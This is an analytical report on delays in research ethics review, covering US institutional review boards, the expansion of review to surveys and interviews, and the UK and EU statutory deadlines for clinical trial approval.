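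Shared review boards are often slowest the first time they are used. In a trial of a medical device for children, the first hospital took 11 months to get approval from the shared board, while later hospitals averaged one month, according to *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*. A network that runs many trials can avoid repeating the early work for each one. StrokeNet, an NIH network for stroke research, signed its first agreements with 25 regional centres in a median of 30 days in 2014 and has since used the same central board for successive trials.

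When StrokeNet replaced those agreements in 2022 and 2023, the hospitals took more than 100 days on average to sign the new ones. Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review*, attribute the slow signing to outdated contact details and to a lack of urgency while the old agreements still had months left to run. No agreement expired before its replacement was ready, so the wait doesn't appear to have delayed any research.

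Single review may also take more time than it saves in simple studies. At most institutions, boards approve minimal-risk work in under two weeks, according to Green's team, and arranging for one board to cover every site can take more effort than getting those local approvals. The workshop's participants wanted exceptions for such studies, which seems sensible because the evidence against repeated local review comes mainly from large trials.

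FDA proposed its own single-board requirement in 2022, and Linke and colleagues still described it as a proposal in January 2026. In July, Pearce (2026) wrote in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* that the existing federal mandate doesn't cover company-funded trials regulated by FDA. Many of those companies already use central boards by choice. The proposed rule would leave out some drug and device studies that NIH or the Common Rule covers, so researchers could still face different requirements for similar trials.

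Pearce was replying to Min-Fu Tsan, who had defended the boards. According to Pearce, Tsan argued that there is no evidence that board review delays trials and that the single-board rule has removed the delays caused by multiple reviews. Pearce is right that both claims go too far, since the IREx figures alone show long waits after the rule took effect. But Pearce, who wants patients to have more say over the risks they take, also cites a median of 216 days from a study's kickoff call to central approval as a sign of continuing delay. That interval includes the time researchers spend preparing the application, so the board is responsible for only part of it.

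### Why the boards became cautious

In June 1998, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services warned that heavy workloads and conflicts of interest were straining review boards' ability to protect participants. In response, Gary Ellis, who ran the federal office that oversaw the boards, enforced the rules much more strictly. In March 1999, his office suspended more than 1,000 studies at veterans' hospitals over violations of informed consent. That May, it stopped all human research at Duke University Medical Center for four days, according to *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, a blog post that corrects the dates in a popular account of the period.

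Ellis left in June 2000, and a new office took over. A year later Ellen Roche, a volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, died. On July 19, 2001, the new office suspended all federally funded human research there. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, counts eight major hospitals and universities where the government suspended or restricted research between 1998 and 2002. The blog post gives a count of eight by 2000, before the Johns Hopkins suspension, so at least one of the counts or its dates must be wrong.

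Duke directly lost only four days of research, but every university could see that it might be next. When a board asks for another revision, it delays one team by a few weeks, but missing a serious problem or failing to document a decision could cost every researcher at the institution their federal money. IFP argues that federal inspectors in those years often objected to missing records rather than to unethical studies, and that universities hired full-time compliance staff in response. The sociologist Sarah Babb concludes in *Regulating Human Research* that the boards increasingly served to protect institutions from penalties.

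This explanation is convincing as an account of incentives, but the size of the effect can't be measured from the timing data. The Vanderbilt, heart trial and California records all begin in 2001 or later, so they don't cover the same boards before the crackdown. The new staff may also have saved some time. In California, boards with a higher share of professionally certified staff approved trials faster, and boards whose staff handled more protocols each were slower.

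### What has shortened reviews

A team at Columbia University examined the minutes for 33 protocols that had needed at least two full board meetings before approval in 2019, and compared them with 244 that won approval faster. Most of the delays arose because researchers hadn't described their studies adequately, according to Relias Media's *Quality Improvement Project Reveals Reasons for Long IRB Approval Process*. Consent forms contained too much jargon, and some applications were unclear about safety risks, data security or how long the study would last.

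The lead author was an intern in Columbia's own research protection office, and a board's minutes are likely to record applicants' mistakes more fully than its own. Even so, the team found that both the applicants and the board were at fault. Some of the board's letters were hard to understand, and some reviewers raised problems in the second or third round that they could have caught in the first.

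The Boston University figures seem to contradict this, since full-board applications spent a median of 21 days in the board's office and one day with the researchers. But one spent 53 days with the researchers. Columbia's team was looking at slow cases, and poor applications probably explain many of the slowest approvals but much less of the ordinary wait.

Face-to-face meetings should shorten reviews that are delayed by long exchanges of letters. After trying closer pre-review and a search for wasteful steps, one institution introduced a "Real-Time IRB", in which investigators met the committee in person and worked through its concerns with the members. Pearce reports that turnaround fell from 63 days to 18.8, and considers this perhaps the strongest evidence that boards cause avoidable delay. The result is impressive because the committee still reviewed the studies but reached a decision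 in less than a third of the time. It would be less impressive if the investigators who took part were better prepared than the others. Cutting 44 days from the approval time also lets a trial open 44 days sooner only if nothing else is holding it up.

Experienced staff can have a similar effect. In a study that needed approval at 48 veterans' hospitals, the median approval time fell from 255 days in the first phase to 94 in the second. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* attributes the improvement mainly to one new employee who knew how IRBs worked. The IRBs needed only two to four weeks. Most of the wait came from separate research committees, many of which wanted to see much the same documents first.

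The California boards reported a broader improvement. Their median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the project to 62 in the third, while they were receiving monthly reports on their own data. Part of that fall may be due to how the study selected trials, since it included only those that the boards both received and approved in 2014. A trial submitted in January could take most of a year and still be included, but one submitted in September had to be approved within about three or four months. If the quarters refer to submission dates, as the 103-day figure suggests, the slowest trials of the third quarter are missing from the data.

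Dilts recommends removing steps that don't help anyone. His team judged that fewer than a third of the steps in Vanderbilt's IRB process added value. As an example, he describes an office where staff might spend a day making 25 paper copies of every protocol when they could send one email. StrokeNet found a larger saving. At ten sampled sites in one of its trials, 29 of the 48 changes its central board approved concerned only site personnel. The network now lets each hospital check most of its own staff, and the board reviews only the lead investigators and anyone who declares a conflict of interest.

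### Letting researchers choose their board

IFP wants to go further and let researchers leave a slow board. Under its proposal, a federally funded researcher could choose any registered board that met standards the university had set in advance, and the university would have to accept the choice. Most universities now cover review from overhead, but researchers would instead pay for it from an itemized line in the grant budget, so a slow board would lose money as well as work.

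Federal rules already allow universities to rely on outside boards, and companies routinely use them. Independent boards, which charge a fee and belong to no single hospital or university, reviewed 25 percent of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. Four medical centres in the New York area founded one of them, BRANY, in 1998 because their own boards were too slow to attract company trials. IFP compared the published fees of 44 universities with those of three independent boards and found that both groups charged companies similar amounts, although the independent boards charged more for continuing review.

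The evidence for speed is weaker than the evidence on price. IFP compares BRANY's published times with one veterans' medical centre's times from 2009 to 2011. It considers that centre representative based on informal conversations with academics. The 48-hospital study showed that veterans' hospitals often had an extra research committee, and IFP's comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the studies that the two boards received. IFP also describes a biobank study that took 2.5 years to get approval, but one case can't show how common such delays are.

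Advarra, one of the largest independent review boards, advertises four to five business days from submission to review for a new multi-site protocol, though questions that need an answer can extend this. A hospital that reports the time to final approval will look slower than Advarra even if it works at the same speed.

IFP also uses the INVESTED result, without mentioning that the 121-day figure came from one site. It presents Silberman and Kahn's review as systematic support for its view that boards impose substantial burdens, but their claim was weaker. The independent boards are probably faster, given how often they meet and how many companies choose them, but IFP's evidence doesn't show by how much.

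The main objection is that researchers would shop for lenient boards. Competition would reward speed more reliably than care, because researchers can easily see how fast a board is, while patients can't easily see how carefully it reads a protocol. IFP answers that independent boards follow the same federal rules, risk losing their business if they fail an audit, and have no stake in the university's grants or its star scientists. The Jesse Gelsinger case gives the last point some support, since financial conflicts at the university were part of it.

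IFP also says there is no evidence that university boards are ethically better than independent ones, but this is a poor reason for confidence because hardly anyone has measured the quality of review at either. IFP's answer also depends on more federal inspections, yet it rejects other reforms on the grounds that the government lacks the capacity to monitor thousands of institutions. Inspecting a few large independent boards would be much easier, but the inspections would have to start before competition began to reward leniency. Requiring researchers to tell a new board about any earlier rejection would also make it harder to shop for a lenient board, and would take almost no time.

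A choice of review boards would leave several causes of delay in place. The university would still negotiate the contract and run its biosafety, radiation and pharmacy reviews, which IFP's proposal deliberately leaves under local control. At the California campuses, the number of those reviews was among the strongest predictors of a long wait.

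## Ethics review of surveys, interviews and other minimal-risk research

The boards that review drug trials also review studies that use questionnaires, recorded interviews or stored blood samples. Most of these studies carry minimal risk. Many are also short, so the same wait lengthens them proportionally more than it lengthens a drug trial. US rules have exempted many such studies from board review since 1981, yet some exempt studies have waited almost as long as studies that required review.

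### How medical rules came to cover interviews

In February 1966 the US Public Health Service announced that it would fund research on people only if the researcher's colleagues had reviewed it first. The concern was over medical experiments, such as one in Brooklyn in which a doctor injected 22 patients with cancer cells without telling them what he was doing. Dael Wolfle, who helped write the recommendation behind the policy, later said that he and his colleagues had certainly not meant it to cover surveys and questionnaires. But the NIH director, James Shannon, thought a scientist who probed an insecure person's sex life could cause more trouble than one with a needle. That December the service extended the policy to the behavioural and social sciences, according to *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag 2009), a history that draws on government archives.

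Formal regulations followed in 1974, after reporters exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the government had watched syphilis go untreated in 399 Black men for forty years. Officials rushed the regulations out because they feared that Congress would give the job to another agency. A national commission then proposed the definitions that widened the rules most. Research now means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher gets either data through interaction or identifiable private information. These definitions cover clinical trials, but also a sociologist's interviews and laboratory studies of stored samples labelled with patients' names.

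The 1981 regulations again exempted most social research from review. A survey or interview needed review only if the researcher recorded who the respondents were, the answers could harm them, and the questions dealt with sensitive behaviour such as drug use. The regulations also covered only research that the federal health department funded. Schrag thinks probably just a handful of projects a year still needed review.

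That freedom didn't last. Within months, the federal office that oversaw the boards offered universities a model "assurance", the written promise they make to receive federal research money. The office encouraged them to apply the federal standards to all their research, whoever paid for it, and by one estimate most had signed by 1985. In 1991 the Common Rule dropped the condition about sensitive behaviour and added damage to reputation to the list of harms. An interview on almost any subject could now need review if it recorded names and embarrassing answers. In 1995 the office told boards that researchers should not decide for themselves whether their work was exempt.

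Universities had their own reasons to go along. *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013), a report from the American Association of University Professors, mentions fear of lawsuits from participants and the importance of federal money. The federal suspensions around 2000 made the money a much stronger reason. At the University of Chicago, nearly 80 percent of the projects before the social science board had no federal funding, according to the law professor David Hyman in *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (2007).

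The chance of a federal inspection is very small. The Government Accountability Office counted about 2,300 US boards in its report *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), and one of the agencies that inspect them aimed to make only three or four routine visits a year. But administrators may reasonably fear even a small risk of a suspension.

### The argument over mission creep

Critics call this expansion "mission creep", a term that a University of Illinois white paper used in 2005. They object partly on safety grounds. The paper argued that boards spend their effort on low-risk research and so have less left for studies that could seriously hurt someone, according to a summary by the American Historical Association (2006). C. K. Gunsalus, a scholar at Illinois, wanted boards to leave oral history and journalism alone and let academic departments oversee surveys. The University of Illinois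 News Bureau's *Boards that oversee human-subject research need overhaul* reported that she also proposed a complaint system to deal with researchers who behave badly. Such a system would act only after a complaint, so researchers would not have to wait for it before starting work.

In *The New Censorship*, the legal scholar Hamburger (2004) argues on constitutional grounds that a professor who must get permission before asking people about their politics is in much the same position as a printer who needed a licence in seventeenth-century England. The AAUP had answered a version of this argument in 2001, when it said that scholars have no right to federal money without conditions. That answer works for funded research but hardly applies to most of the Chicago projects. For unfunded work, the AAUP relied on the scholar's professional duty not to harm people. Hamburger replies that such a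 duty doesn't settle how a university should enforce it.

Defenders of review say that talking to people can hurt them. Someone who admits to a crime or a drug habit could lose a job if the answers leak, and questions about abuse may distress people. Some psychology experiments deceive their participants, who can't consent to something they don't know about. In 1975 MIT's board stopped an assistant professor from interviewing activists who were breaking the law to oppose school busing in Boston, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. The activists faced a real risk, but stopping the interviews also meant losing research on one of the city's most important disputes.

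The limited evidence suggests that such harm was rare. The national commission surveyed 2,039 projects in 1976, and only three reported a breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed a participant. Four of the 729 behavioural projects reported harmful effects. Charles McCarthy, who ran the federal oversight office, argued that there were few documented abuses because review was working. The survey can't refute him, because it studied how boards operated and had no comparison group of projects without review, but he had no evidence for his explanation either. A comparison with other countries might be a better test. According to the AAUP, Germany and the Netherlands required ethics review only for clinical medical trials in 2012, but the AAUP doesn't compare the harm from surveys there with the harm in the United States.

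Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's ethics review board, offered a compromise in 1979. He accepted that social research had left some people humiliated or outraged, but thought a free society had to tolerate that, as it does with journalism. He would have required prior review of research on competent adults only if a study deceived them, intruded on their bodies, or denied them resources they needed or were used to receiving. Twelve scholarly and education associations backed the idea.

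Pattullo's rule deals well with deception, and also with distress, because an informed adult can refuse to answer. It is weakest on data leaks, which participants can't prevent by leaving the study. The AAUP responds that board members have no special skill in judging how researchers store data. If so, a common standard for data security would protect participants at least as well as board review. Researchers could meet it without waiting for anyone to read their questionnaire, though someone would still have to check that they complied.

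### Whether the lighter tracks were faster

Two American comparisons support different conclusions. One covers all 103 new protocols that a large Veterans Affairs medical centre received from June 2009 to May 2011, and the other covers the protocol that went to 68 hospitals. The New South Wales averages for 2012 are a useful check.

| Days to approval | Exempt | Expedited or low-risk | Full board |
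|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs centre (median) | 82 | 85 | 131 |
| One protocol at 68 hospitals (median) | Not given | 30 | 25 |
| New South Wales, 2012 (average) | Not given | 32 | 77 |

At the veterans' centre, expedited review was 46 days faster than full review. Exemption saved only another three days, and one exempt study took 437 days to clear. Slow replies from researchers caused 80 percent of the centre's extreme delays.

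The 68-hospital study examined the working conditions of intensive-care nurses, using staff questionnaires, Medicare records and hospital data. Twelve hospitals sent it to the full board, 14 called it exempt, and most of the others gave it expedited review.

Her result doesn't show that full review is generally faster, because the five-day gap compares different hospitals, and those that used the full board may have had shorter queues. The veterans' centre figures come from one place but compare different studies, and differences between the studies could also have affected the times. Considered with the Australian averages, these results probably mean that expedited review usually saves time but can lose that advantage at a badly organized board. Exemption should save the most time, but it saved almost none at the one American centre with figures for it.

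The 1995 guidance explains much of this, because researchers who can't declare their own work exempt have to fill in a form and wait for someone to read it. Government lawyers foresaw the problem when they drafted the exemptions in 1979. They planned to let researchers decide whether their work was exempt, because an independent check might turn out much like the review it was meant to replace. Many boards went on to review exempt studies just to confirm that they were exempt, as Hyman complained in 2007.

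Exempt and expedited applications also share staff with everything else, so a surge of complicated trials can delay a harmless questionnaire. One board member quoted in *Ethical, regulatory, and practical barriers to COVID-19 research* said that protocols rose by about 30 percent during the pandemic with no new staff, and that the average turnaround for minimal-risk studies doubled. Delays in a queue often grow faster than the workload. In the simplest mathematical model, the average time to finish a job is 1/(*m* − *a*), where *m* is the number of jobs the staff can handle per day and *a* is the number that arrive. If the staff were busy 62.5 percent of the time before the rise, 30 percent more arrivals would double the turnaround.

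Marjorie Speers, who ran the accreditation body for these review programmes, told Relias Media about another problem with expedited review. An institution may have only a couple of people who do it, and they may be less confident deciding alone than at a meeting. A single reviewer can also put a file aside, because no meeting date is set for it.

Some studies get the wrong level of review. Hyman describes a multi-site study that researchers had designed to qualify for expedited review, but 31 sites insisted on full board review, one exempted it and one rejected it. Some researchers also request more review than their studies need. Young (2019), in *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*, reports that a supervisor at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia said her office received applications for expedited review that could have been exempt.

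### The biobank study

The 2.5-year wait that IFP reports was for a rare-disease study that used only samples already in a biobank, a store of tissue or blood kept for research. Nobody had to take a drug or give more blood. Before 2019, the rules exempted work on existing samples if the researcher recorded the data in a way that couldn't identify the donors.

The university discouraged the researchers from writing their own application and made them use an "IRB writer" on its staff. The writer took six months to produce a first draft. A series of contradictory edits and new demands followed, and all of them had to go through the same writer. Federal rules don't require such a writer, so the university created this bottleneck itself. If a board measured review time from submission, its figures would also leave out the six months spent on the first draft.

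IFP later described the study, without names, to an independent board. The board thought the study would almost certainly be exempt, and estimated a fee of $1,105 and a wait of about seven days. If the laboratory work took six months, a seven-day wait would make the project about 4 percent longer, while a 2.5-year wait would make it six times as long.

This is one anonymous account in an advocacy paper, and it omits the university's side. The independent board had seen only a description when it gave its estimate to a possible customer. But even if its actual decision had taken two months, that would not account for most of the delay. The slowest exempt study at the veterans' centre took less than half as long, so the biobank case is probably extreme even among slow cases.

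### What the 2018 rule exempted

The revised Common Rule took effect in January 2019, a year later than planned. An earlier proposal would have excluded some kinds of research completely, but commenters asked who would decide whether an exclusion applied. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* reports that the government dropped the proposal and widened the exemptions instead. The revised rule still excluded oral history, journalism and biography, because its new definition of research omits work that focuses on the particular people it describes.

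The exemption for surveys and interviews now extends to answers that are both identifiable and sensitive, but these studies must still wait for the board to find their privacy protections adequate. Relias Media's *Preparation Needed to Follow Common Rule Exemption Changes* calls this extension one of the important changes. Another exemption covers brief, harmless experiments with consenting adults, such as online games. Two more cover the storage and reuse of identifiable samples and data when donors have given broad consent to future research. Studies approved on the expedited track no longer need a yearly review.

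The revised Common Rule left institutions to decide who makes exemption decisions. Before the rule took effect, Evans (2017) reported in *Social Research Exemptions and Common Rule* that institutions also had to decide how to handle research without federal money. Some simplified the process. Boise State University cut its exempt application to three pages, according to its *Revised Common Rule Implementation*.

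The best evidence on workload again comes from veterans' hospitals. *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections* (Tsan, 2025) used audits from 107 to 109 of them. Exempt studies rose from 6.1 percent of active protocols in 2016 to 21.9 percent in 2024. The share of audited protocols that needed continuing review fell from 83.2 to 46.9 percent, so researchers and boards have less yearly paperwork.

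Tsan didn't measure approval times. He told the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck that exemption saves a lot of time because researchers can go ahead without board review, but that is true only if someone confirms the exemption quickly. Going by the veterans' centre's old median approval times, moving a study from the expedited to the exempt track would have saved three days. The drop in yearly reviews may have helped more by freeing staff to handle new applications, but there are no dates to check this against.

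Tsan also argues that the new rule weakened protection. Missing consent documents rose from 0.03 percent in 2016 to 0.12 percent in 2024, which he reports as a 300 percent deterioration, but the rate had already reached 0.11 percent in 2018, before the rule took effect. Missing permissions to use health information rose from 0.56 to 0.85 percent, peaking in 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals. Serious unexpected harms from research showed no trend. These figures justify continued auditing, but they are weak evidence that the lighter rules harmed anyone.

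### Objections to unpopular topics

Under the Common Rule, boards should not weigh a study's possible long-range effects on public policy. Some researchers say boards block unpopular topics anyway and use ethics as the excuse. *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed*, a recent complaint by Honeycutt and Weiss of the free-speech group FIRE, describes a delay of almost a year for a project on public records, and "punitive audits" of surveys that asked professors about free speech.

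In *How Institutional Review Boards can be (and are) Weaponized Against Academic Freedom*, former board chairs Hehman and Salmon describe a proposal to interview students who worked as lap dancers. The committee approved it on the condition that the researchers not invite any of the university's own students, which looks more like concern for the university's image than for the dancers. Hehman and Salmon also quote a board chair who thought boards could protect a university's reputation by "weeding out politically sensitive studies before they are approved".

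Their other cases vary in strength. The anthropologist Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers in prison, and his board doubted that prisoners could consent freely. The board's demands were badly suited to an Indonesian military prison, but whether prisoners can consent freely is an ethical question. Northwestern University investigated the sex researcher Michael Bailey for more than two years over a book that had angered some transgender readers, and then cleared him. The investigation may well have discouraged other researchers, but it began after the book was published, so prior review didn't delay the book.

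Melvin Guyer's case at the University of Michigan is more relevant. He wanted to check a published account of a recovered childhood memory, and the review board's administrator and chair agreed that his project was exempt. A month later the board rejected the project and recommended a reprimand. A new chair reversed that decision about a year after Guyer first asked.

Cases like these can't show how often boards object to a topic, because mostly researchers who lost time tell these stories. In 1985 the psychologist Stephen Ceci and his colleagues produced better evidence by comparing how boards treated politically sensitive proposals and similar but less controversial ones. Boards were less likely to approve the sensitive ones. Honeycutt and Weiss themselves call the evidence tentative, and it is four decades old.

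Boards could also become stricter without any political motive. In experiments by the psychologist David Levari and his colleagues, volunteers acted as board members. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the volunteers began to reject ambiguous ones they would have approved earlier. They weren't trained reviewers, but the result suggests that a board reviewing mostly harmless studies may keep finding problems at much the same rate.

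The Academic Freedom Alliance, a group of professors, has endorsed ten reforms, including more openness about decisions and a "science advocate" on each board. Openness would probably do more to settle the dispute, because researchers could repeat Ceci's comparison on real applications if boards published their rejections and delays by topic, with reasons.

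## Legal deadlines for ethics review in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The law in the United Kingdom and the European Union limits how long reviewers may take to decide on a drug trial, while American review boards have no legal deadline for deciding on a study. How much a limit helps researchers depends on when the period starts, whether it pauses while they answer reviewers' questions, how many times reviewers may ask questions, and what happens if reviewers miss the deadline.

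The time limit usually starts when officials receive or confirm a valid (complete) application, so time spent supplying a missing document may not count. Under tacit approval, a trial can go ahead if nobody has objected by the deadline. Without tacit approval, the researcher must wait for a decision even if the committee misses its legal deadline.

### British deadlines before and after April 2026

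The older British limit came from a 2001 EU directive, which the UK applied through *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004*. An ethics committee had 60 days from receiving a valid application to give its opinion. For gene therapy and similar products it had 90 days, or 180 if it consulted specialists. If the committee asked for more information, the days spent waiting for the answer did not count toward the limit.

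The chief investigator, the health professional primarily responsible for the trial, applied to one committee, whose opinion covered every site in the country. British drug trials therefore had single ethics review more than a decade before NIH required it for most of its multi-site research.

The sponsor, meaning the company or institution responsible for the trial, also needed authorization from the medicines regulator, now the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under the 2004 rules, a trial of an ordinary medicine counted as authorized if the regulator sent no notice within 30 days. But the trial also needed a favourable ethics opinion, and a committee's silence did not count as one. The only exception applied when the committee or the regulator had rejected a change to an approved trial and the sponsor then modified the change. The sponsor could go ahead with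 the modified change unless the committee or the regulator objected within 14 days.

Since January 2022, all new drug trials have gone through combined review, according to the UK government's guidance, *Clinical trials for medicines*. The sponsor makes one application, the MHRA and the ethics committee coordinate their reviews, and the sponsor gets one decision. Running the two reviews in parallel can save a lot of time. *Resource use, costs, and approval times*, a Swiss study of trial preparation, cites 16 tuberculosis trials in South Africa in which the medicines regulator took a median of 122 days and the ethics committees 60. Those reviews would take about six months in sequence and about four in parallel.

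*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* made combined review the legal norm and shortened the limits from April 28, 2026.

| | 2004 rules | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer from the ethics committee | 60 days | 30 days |
| First answer from the regulator | 30 days | 30 days, in the same notice |
| Applicant's time to answer ethics questions | No limit, clock stopped | 60 days, which officials can extend |
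| Answer after the applicant replies | What remained of the 60 days | 10 days |
| Regulator misses its deadline | Ordinary trials count as authorized | No tacit approval |

Officials also have seven days to confirm that an application is valid, and the 30-day period starts when they confirm it. If the sponsor chooses a later ethics meeting than the next available one, the period starts a week before that meeting. Consulting outside experts adds 90 days.

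The new limits are shorter than the old ones but less strict. Under the 2004 rules, the committee "shall" give its opinion in time, while reviewers must now take "all reasonable steps" to do so. Reviewers can also meet the 30-day limit without making a final decision by sending a notice that they do not approve the trial, which also serves as a request for further information. They can make only one such request. After the reply, they must approve the trial, approve it with conditions, or reject it, and a rejection ends the application.

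The longest ordinary path is therefore 7 + 30 + 60 + 10 = 107 days, of which the sponsor controls 60.

The MHRA can now authorize some lower-risk trials without further assessment, relying on the sponsor's statement that the trial qualifies. These include trials of licensed drugs in their normal use and trials that the EU or the United States has already approved. The ethics committee must still consider every application at a full meeting of at least five members, so the ethics review will probably determine how long approval takes for these trials.

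### The European timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) replaced the directive. A sponsor sends one application through an online portal to every country where the trial will run, and one of those countries, the reporting member state, leads the assessment. The countries share Part I of the assessment, which covers the science, the risks and benefits, and the manufacture of the drug. Each country carries out Part II separately, checking matters such as consent, recruitment, payments to participants and the suitability of its sites. National law determines how the ethics committee takes part, but the committee must keep to the assessment's timetable.

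| Step | Who acts | Longest time in days | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | Reporting country | 10 | 10 |
| Supply what is missing | Sponsor | 10 | 20 |
| Check again | Reporting country | 5 | 25 |
| Assess Parts I and II | All countries | 45 | 70 |
| Answer questions | Sponsor | 12 | 82 |
| Assess the answers | All countries | 19 | 101 |
| Decide | Each country | 5 | 106 |

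A complete application that raises no questions should take at most 60 days. The commonly quoted limit of 75 days also assumes no questions but includes 15 days for repairing an incomplete application. For advanced therapies (such as gene and cell therapies) and certain biotechnology products, the reporting country can take 50 more days to consult experts. The longest path, including time for repairs and questions, is 156 days.

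In the European Union, the time a sponsor takes to answer reviewers' questions counts toward the legal deadline. Questions extend the assessment by at most 31 days, of which the sponsor may use no more than 12. Reviewers can ask more than once within that time but aim to send one request, according to *Assessment of part I or part I II*, guidance from CCMO, the Dutch authority for research on humans.

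The British and European limits are nearly the same in total, but they divide the time differently between reviewers and sponsors. British reviewers have 47 of the 107 days, while European reviewers have 84 of the 106. If a sponsor submits a complete application and answers all the questions in a week, the British procedure ends within 54 days and the European one within 86. The British rules also give sponsors more time to reply.

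How tacit approval works in the European Union depends on the stage of review. An application counts as complete if the reporting country doesn't say in time whether it is. If a country misses the five-day limit for its decision, the Part I conclusion becomes the decision. Read literally, this second rule would let a country approve a trial by default before it had finished checking the consent forms.

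Tacit approval does not apply to the long stage in between. According to CCMO, if the Part I report is late, no country has a conclusion to act on, and the sponsor has to resubmit the application. An application also lapses if the sponsor misses a deadline for answering, and the sponsor then has to start again.

### The proposed Biotech Act

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed that December, would shorten this timetable. Morgan Lewis' *The European Commission Proposes Biotech Act to Support Development of Biotech Products* (2026) reports that the limit would fall from 75 days to 47 for applications that raise no questions, and from 106 to 76 for those that do. Hogan Lovells' *EU Biotech Act*, another law firm's summary, gives 75 days instead of 76. The proposal would also remove the extra 50 days for advanced therapies, according to the European Commission's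 *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026). If the ordinary limits then applied to these therapies, their maximum review time would fall by about half.

Health ministers first debated the proposal on June 16, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The Council of the EU (2026) scheduled detailed talks on the clinical trial changes for July 9 and 10. The Act was still a proposal in early October.

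The Commission wants to reverse a decline in Europe's share of the world's clinical trials, which fell from 18 percent in 2013 to 9 percent in 2023. Slow approval may have contributed, but China's share grew by about 20 percentage points over the same years, which would have reduced the combined share of all other countries however quickly Europe approved trials. The Commission expects its changes to bring 10 to 30 percent more trials to the EU and give patients access to new treatments five to ten years earlier. The second estimate covers many measures besides the deadlines, but it still looks far too high for a package whose main effect on approval is to save about a month.

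### Whether approval became faster

The three available comparisons disagree.

| Days to approval | Earlier or local rules | Later or common rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU sites under local law and under the 2001 directive (median) | 59 | 75 |
| Nine countries, one trial before and one after the 2014 regulation (median) | 148 | 80 |
| UK drug trials before and after streamlining (average) | 91 | 41 |

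In the first comparison, from a study by Heerspink and colleagues cited in *Resource use, costs, and approval times*, approval took 16 days longer at sites whose authorities followed the directive than at sites under local law. It was unclear how Heerspink's team collected the data or how large the sample was, so this is weak evidence that the directive slowed approval. But it doesn't support the idea that the 60-day limit made approval faster.

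The second, stronger comparison comes from *Experiences and challenges with the new European Clinical Trials Regulation*, which reports the dates for several trials. The first trial, Bari-SolidAct, used a voluntary procedure in which countries assessed the application together and then approved it one by one. The joint assessment took 56 days, but the median country didn't give its final approval until day 158, so the national steps took about 100 days. A later trial, AXL-SolidAct, had a single timetable for both stages under the new regulation.

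Nine countries approved both trials, and all nine were faster the second time, under the regulation. Luxembourg's approval time fell from 217 days to 80, but France's fell only from 83 to 78. Across the nine countries, the range narrowed from 83–217 days to 77–98 days. A shared deadline seems to help the slowest countries most, which matters a lot to a trial that needs patients from all of them.

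All nine countries met the 106-day limit, but none was much faster than France had been without the limit. Eight of them finished between day 77 and day 84, probably because they all had to wait for the same Part I report. In a third trial, MOSAIC, seven of the eight countries took between 41 and 86 days, and Italy took 16.

These are only three trials, and the SolidAct sponsors may have learned from their first application. The reform also created some extra work. Moving Bari-SolidAct to the new system after every country had approved it took between 43 and 71 days, though the trial could presumably continue in the meantime.

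In the UK, the average had already fallen from 91 days to 41 six months before the new limits took effect, according to *Preparing for reform* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve. Officials seem to have achieved this under the old 60-day rule, perhaps through combined review, better staffing, or preparation for the new law. We can't tell from the average which of these mattered, or whether the mix of trials changed.

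The earlier average of 91 days also shows how little the 60-day limit guaranteed. Either reviewers often missed the limit, or the clock was stopped for about a third of the wait. Gene therapy trials had longer limits, which could explain some of the excess but probably not most of it.

### Central and local ethics review

Both Britain and the EU moved towards one shared review. A comparison of 58 European centres that took part in the same study found that shared review was slower than asking each hospital's committee.

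| Kind of ethics review | Centres | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Local committee only | 10 | 50 |
| Central approval valid for the whole country | 16 | 98 |
| Central approval, then a brief local review | 15 | 104 |
| Central approval, then a full local review | 17 | 189 |

Together, the centres with central review took a median of 138 days. The difference from local review was statistically significant, but the test treated each centre as a separate case. One central decision can cover many centres, so the 48 centres with central review represent far fewer than 48 decisions, and a slow committee in one or two countries could account for much of the gap. The figures also don't measure the researchers' workload. Ten hospitals that each take 50 days in parallel finish sooner than a national committee that takes 98, but the researchers have to deal with ten committees.

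Among the centrally reviewed centres, those that then did a full local review had a median time about three months longer, while those that did a brief one had only six extra days. American hospitals also lost time when they repeated reviews they had handed to a single board.

An older study of 18 countries, *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study*, found no clear difference in approval time between countries with central approval and the others. It describes applications made between 2005 and 2007 for research on critically ill patients. The median was one month in countries with central approval and two in the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Individual countries varied much more. Nine approved the study within a month, six took more than six months, and Hungary took over two years, including a rejection and an appeal, by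 which time it was too late to recruit hospitals there. The directive's 60-day limit did not apply because this was a genetic study, not a drug trial.

### Where the delay can go

A deadline can also shift delay to a stage it doesn't cover, most obviously the time before submission. The EU gives sponsors only 12 days to answer questions and cancels the application if they are late, so a careful sponsor will prepare answers to likely questions before applying. Approval would then look faster even though the whole project took just as long.

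The best figures on preparation time predate the current regulation. *Ethical and procedural issues for applying researcher-driven multi-national paediatric clinical trials* covers coordinating centres in seven countries. Those in the EU took a median of 11.7 months to prepare their applications, compared with 20.4 months for those outside it, so displacement by European deadlines probably wasn't the main cause of the long preparation.

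The same EU centres then waited a median of 17.1 months between submission and approval, and the fastest waited 7.3 months. The 60-day limit did little to protect these researchers from delay, whether because somebody missed it, the clock stopped for long periods, or the sponsor had to apply more than once.

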